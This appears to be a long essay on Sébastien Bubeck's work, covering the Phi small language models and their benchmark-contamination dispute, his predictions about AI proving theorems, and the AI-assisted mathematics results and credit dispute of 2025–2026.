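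In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) explain why synthetic text might be easier to learn from. A person who has worked out a mathematical problem elsewhere may write the answer first, so a model trained on next-word prediction has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the steps. When another model writes the text, it produces one word at a time, so each word is a plausible continuation of the words before it. They call this "spoonfeeding".

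They also found that a test model trained only on synthetic data beat phi-3 on most benchmarks, including by 12 percentage points on HumanEval, but fell 15 points behind it on a trivia benchmark. Textbooks can teach a method with a few good examples, but a model cannot work out an obscure fact that its training text leaves out. For this reason, phi-4's training data kept some web text, but the model still invented biographies when asked about made-up people.

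Microsoft added reasoning and multimodal versions of phi-4 in 2025. Newer models had far surpassed the original phi-4 by 2026, but research on its main idea continues. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which cites phi-1.5 and phi-2, reports that synthetic textbooks make better training data when their material is organized at the level of a whole book.

### The contamination dispute

High scores from such small models made other researchers suspicious. Benchmark contamination was a particular risk for Phi, because the larger models that generated its exercises might have been trained on the benchmarks and reproduced close variants of the questions.

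Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People hired by Scale AI wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to those in GSM8K. When they mixed one new problem with four old ones, people picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than the old in 15 minutes. A model that did clearly worse on the new set had therefore probably become too closely fitted to the old one.

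phi-1.5 fell from 32% to 27%, and phi-2 from 57% to 50%. The drops for four versions of phi-3 ranged from 1 to 4 percentage points. GPT-4 did about 1 point better on the new problems. With a different prompt, phi-1.5 still fell by 5 points, but phi-2 fell by only 3, and the results for phi-3 ranged from a drop of 3.5 points to a slight gain. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Phi family was systematically overfitted, as were Mistral's models and, to a lesser extent, several others.

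This is good evidence that the published scores were somewhat inflated, but not that the models had merely memorized answers. phi-2 solved half of the new problems, close to the 54% solved by a version of Llama 2 with over 25 times as many parameters. A drop also doesn't prove that the test questions were in the training data. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can also cause one by collecting data that resembles a benchmark, or by choosing the version of a model that scores best on it.

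Gunasekar and colleagues had tried to answer the objection in advance. They removed every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem, up to 354,000 of the 880,000, and retrained phi-1. Its score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a helpful prompt. They took this as proof that contamination did not explain the result.

Their detailed figures are less favorable. On the 48 HumanEval problems with no close match among the original exercises, the retrained phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder 15, so phi-1's whole lead came from the other 116. A separate team also wrote 50 unusual new problems, and GPT-4 graded the models' answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, though the paper calls phi-1's score "significantly higher". The exercises apparently prepared phi-1 very well for HumanEval-style problems. On less familiar ones it roughly matched a model twelve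 times its size, which is still impressive but less so than the headline score suggests.

The evidence against memorization was stronger for phi-4. Abdin and colleagues tested it on the American AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics competitions of November 2024, which took place after they had collected all the training data, so memorized questions cannot explain its scores. They chose the model's final settings before looking at the results. On average, phi-4 beat models of similar size and also much larger ones, though not the reasoning model QwQ, which had more than twice as many parameters and generated four times as much text. However, the test covers only competition mathematics, and phi-4 was much weaker at following detailed instructions. It could also wrongly answer that 9.9 is smaller than 9.11.

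### Data quality and scale

Li and colleagues asked whether large scale was "indispensable for achieving high levels of capability". The Phi models suggest that better data can partly replace scale. A company that wants a cheap model for school mathematics or short programs does not need hundreds of billions of parameters.

But the Phi models depended indirectly on scale, because they learned from larger models. GPT-3.5 wrote phi-1's textbooks, and Abdin and colleagues say that the models before phi-4 largely distilled the abilities of GPT-4, meaning that they learned to imitate a larger "teacher". phi-4 beat its own teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56% to 51%) and competition mathematics (80% to 75%), but it still needed GPT-4o to produce training material. The Phi models also grew. phi-4 had about 11 times as many parameters as phi-1 and processed about 200 times as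 much text in training, or 10 trillion tokens.

Bubeck did not present Phi as a refutation of scaling. The phi-1 paper also describes a 350-million-parameter version trained in the same way, which followed the logic of some requests but could not write the code correctly. He and his co-authors took this to confirm that the number of parameters matters for emergence.

Phi is harder to reconcile with his March 2023 suggestion that intelligence was the only thing that could unify GPT-4's huge and varied training data. Three months later he was getting good results from a small, carefully chosen collection. That might mean a model can learn to reason without seeing most of the web. But the models that wrote the textbooks had been trained on huge amounts of varied text, and their output may have passed on what they learned from it. Testing between the two explanations would require textbooks of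 the same quality produced without a large model.

### The move to OpenAI

Bubeck, a Microsoft vice president working on generative AI, left for OpenAI in October 2024. Microsoft said he left to further his work toward developing AGI, and that it looked forward to continuing the relationship through his work at OpenAI. The phi-4 report, released two months later, still listed him as an author.

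## Predictions and claims about mathematics

In the March 2023 interview with Microsoft Research, Bubeck said that GPT-4 clearly could not prove theorems that people did not already know how to prove. He said that proving one would be a "very clean and clear demonstration" that a model could produce new knowledge. He thought it "plausible" that models would do this, but he wasn't sure. He gave no date, which made the prediction hard to disprove, but he did specify what would count as success.

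### The Riemann hypothesis

In the same interview he imagined GPT-5 using concepts no human could understand to prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. "I guess it is proven, but is that really what we human beings wanted?" he asked. Something close to this thought experiment happened less than four years later.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and the hypothesis implies that its error never grows much faster than √x. Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Bubeck had no part in the proof, which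 consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code.

Lean can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but people still have to make sure that the statement is the right one. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both points within a day. They compared Alpöge's theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo describes his own check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

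Nobody can yet follow the whole argument. Alpöge released no paper in ordinary language. According to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), he first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and the real figure was 60,000. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide with help from AI models, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." This may change, since a shortened version of the proof existed by November 25.

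Bubeck asked whether the hypothesis is "really proven". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, which would rule this one out. That seems too strict, because mathematicians can now safely build on the hypothesis, even though they can't yet learn much from the method. Bubeck seems to hold a similar view. He was willing to call such a result proven, but he said on OpenAI's podcast in April 2026 that people solve problems to understand something.

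The real case also differed from his thought experiment because Claude did not work alone. Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had started by combining two ideas from a simplified setting. He guided the work to the right counterpart of that setting, but wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and reports that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the mathematician Terence Tao still thought in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI. Bubeck's "plausible" was vague, but closer to what happened than either of these views.

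### The debate with McCoy

On December 5, 2024, Bubeck debated Tom McCoy, first author of *Embers of Autoregression*, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. According to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck defended the motion that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient" to produce the "new proof techniques" that would settle "major open mathematical conjectures". The motion's example was P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their solutions can be checked quickly.

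Bubeck's remarks elsewhere can be assembled into a case for the motion, starting with the steady growth in how long models can reason. He considers it an open question whether recombining known ideas, with some added reasoning, can extend human knowledge without limit. If it can, a model that has read most of mathematics and can think for long enough may not need a spark of genius.

McCoy's published work supports the opposing view. In it, language models did worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text, and a new proof technique is unlikely almost by definition, because the training data contain nothing quite like it. Long proofs are harder still because, as Bubeck stresses, a single mistake destroys an entire argument. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects its errors would complete a 500-step proof less than 1% of the time. A model that notices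 and repairs its own mistakes could do far better, so much depends on whether scaling is enough to teach models to do this.

Bubeck recalls that about 80% of the audience opposed the motion at the start and that the audience was about evenly split by the end. He told OpenAI's podcast that the skeptics had been "just so wrong in hindsight", since models were starting to do research-level mathematics eight months later. But he remembered the question as whether scaling LLMs would "help us" resolve major problems, and the actual motion was much stronger. Someone could have expected an LLM to prove P ≠ NP one day and still voted no, because they thought the proof would require new training methods as well as scale.

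Bubeck has since more or less conceded that point. On the podcast he called scaling alone "a wrong framing" and said that OpenAI's progress came from a lot of research and that he could not point to any single element. He could reply that the "methodology" of late 2024 already included training models to reason, but nobody has shown that those methods would have been enough with more computing power.

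The rest of the motion has held up better. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. In "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the proof. The construction is good evidence of a new proof technique, and the conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were both major open problems. P versus NP, the motion's own example, remains open. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof a prediction market put the chance of resolving P versus NP before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, which he considers an overreaction. The skeptics were probably right to dispute the word "sufficient", but Bubeck predicted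 much more accurately what models would soon do.

### The GPT-5 bound

Bubeck dated AI's research-level mathematics to eight months after the debate, and it included a result in his old field, convex optimization. In August 2025 he announced that GPT-5 Pro "can prove new interesting mathematics", giving an example about gradient descent, which minimizes a function by repeatedly stepping downhill.

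With a suitable step size, a plot of the height reached after each step always goes down. The question is whether the curve also flattens steadily, so that no step lowers the height more than the one before. The answer depends on the step size η, measured in units in which the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Guy Barzilai and Ohad Shamir had proved that the curve flattens steadily for η up to 1 and found counterexamples for η between 1.75 and 2, but they left the range from 1 to 1.75 open. Bubeck gave their paper to GPT-5 Pro, which produced a proof for η up to 1.5, and he checked the proof himself.

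A short calculation shows why 1.5 works. Let g₀ and g₁ be the slopes (gradients) at the first two points. Standard inequalities for smooth convex functions give

first gain ≥ η g₀·g₁ + ½|g₀ − g₁|²

second gain ≤ η|g₁|².

Subtracting leaves η g₁·(g₀ − g₁) + ½|g₀ − g₁|². Another standard inequality makes the first of these terms at least (1 − η)|g₀ − g₁|², so

first gain − second gain ≥ (1.5 − η)|g₀ − g₁|².

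The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5, so the second step never gains more than the first. The same argument applies to every later pair of steps.

GPT-5 had settled two-thirds of the open range, but a revised version of the human paper, with an additional author, was already online and proved the result up to 1.75. Bubeck acknowledged this when he announced the bound. GPT-5 probably did not copy the revision, since copying it would likely have given 1.75 rather than 1.5. The result still falls short of Bubeck's 2023 standard, because people already knew how to prove something stronger. The mathematics was also modest, as the short calculation suggests. Bubeck used the more fitting phrase "some minor open problems" in the abstract of his Princeton talk, *Recent advances in LLMs for Mathematics*.

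A clearer example came from Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA and now at OpenAI, who used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about whether Nesterov's accelerated gradient method always converges. He said on OpenAI's podcast that he had failed to solve it in more than 40 hours of work without AI. With ChatGPT it took him 12 hours over three evenings, as he corrected its mistakes and steered it toward approaches that seemed new.

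### The Erdős problems

Two months after the GPT-5 bound, Bubeck made his most criticized claim, which concerned problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks about a thousand of these problems on a website. The site lists a problem as open when Bloom doesn't know of a solution, though one may have been published.

In October 2025 GPT-5 found a paper from an unrelated field that answered an "open" Erdős problem. The paper used different terminology and did not present its result as a solution to the problem, so the model had to make the connection. Mark Sellke, Bubeck's co-author on the law of robustness and by then his colleague at OpenAI, systematically tried the model on the rest of the problems. It found solutions to ten, all already in the literature.

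Bubeck posted that two researchers had found the solutions to ten Erdős problems over a weekend with help from GPT-5. Many people took this to mean ten new proofs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called it embarrassing. According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science team, and other senior people at the company had made similar claims and deleted their posts after mathematicians corrected them.

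On the podcast, Bubeck said that people had misunderstood him and that his post was connected to the earlier one about searching the literature. "Found" can describe a search, but he also said he had been excited because people were still arguing about whether models could "invent new mathematics". Posting about ten solved problems during that argument made the misreading very likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* calls the post misleading, which seems right whatever he intended.

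The claim people thought Bubeck had made in October, that AI had found new solutions, was false at the time but became true within about six months. In January 2026 Tao reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". According to The Decoder, he cautioned that many of these problems had never received serious attention and estimated that AI could solve only 1 or 2% of open problems with minimal human help. By April, Bubeck counted more than ten completely new solutions from ChatGPT and OpenAI's internal models, all of which he considered good enough for top combinatorics journals. An internal OpenAI model then solved a much better-known Erdős problem, dating from 1946, in a way Smithsonian magazine describes as clever.

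### AGI time

On the same podcast, Bubeck described progress using "AGI time", meaning how long a person would have to think to do what a model can imitate. A model at AGI minutes can do what a person does in a few minutes of thought. He said models had gone from seconds to roughly "days slash one week" in four years. He expected them to reach AGI weeks within a year and AGI years within two years. By then, he said, models could do "more or less everything that human researchers do".

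Ryu explained that one obstacle was the limited length of a chat session, which could hold the equivalent of about 50 pages of a mathematics paper. A 30-page paper may summarize months or years of thought, which mathematicians manage by writing notes and returning to them later. He expected models to do the same, because OpenAI's coding tool Codex already condensed its own conversations to keep working on large programs.

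AGI time is a simple idea, but it is hard to measure. Ryu's problem had been open for 42 years, he guessed that it might have taken him another month without AI, and he solved it with ChatGPT in 12 hours. Any of these figures might be the relevant one, and he did part of the thinking himself. Bubeck's trend rests on his own judgment of a few stages. It gives a fair idea of the direction, but it isn't precise enough to forecast "weeks" in one year and "years" in the next.

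### The results of 2026

OpenAI's later results tested that forecast sooner than he expected. In August the company published solutions to ten problems on which no one had made progress for at least a decade. Each cost less than $2,000 to solve. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

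The September result was far bigger. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they can, even when the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents, exchanging messages and running code, found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

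If all the agents had run throughout, that would come to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century. AGI time instead measures how long people would have needed, which is harder to estimate because they had already done much of the work. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who stacked infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination broke down. This could make the force too rough to meet the terms of the prize, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth. Experts would probably have needed months or years for that, so Bubeck's forecast of "weeks" by April 2027 looks too cautious, at least for a system with this much computing power.

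Bubeck directs OpenAI's mathematics research, according to Loupia's *OpenAI accusé d'avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme* (2026). He presented the Navier–Stokes result to the press and handled contact with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related problems. He told Alpöge that the proof had needed "very little human input". That may be true of the mathematics, but by OpenAI's own account, its researchers did a good deal of steering. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them the system's earlier solution for fluids without viscosity, and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups.

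Those contacts led to a public dispute over credit. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started work after hearing of the pair's progress, that Bubeck had twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that Bubeck had threatened his career. In TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck denies asking to take Alpöge's name off his own work. He says they were discussing who might write up OpenAI's proof, and he apologized for the remark about a career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words". OpenAI agrees that rumors prompted its effort but says it never saw the pair's work before they published it. The company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and no independent body has tested either account.

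The results also bear on Bubeck's statement in April that he and his colleagues could get new mathematics out of ChatGPT only because of their years of training and deep understanding of the subject. In September he said that OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the Navier–Stokes proof. In October the company released 377 more results, most of them from a single prompt, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Expertise still mattered for the hardest problem, on which Alpöge worked with Claude for months. It also mattered for Navier–Stokes, where Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's on the same day as the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.
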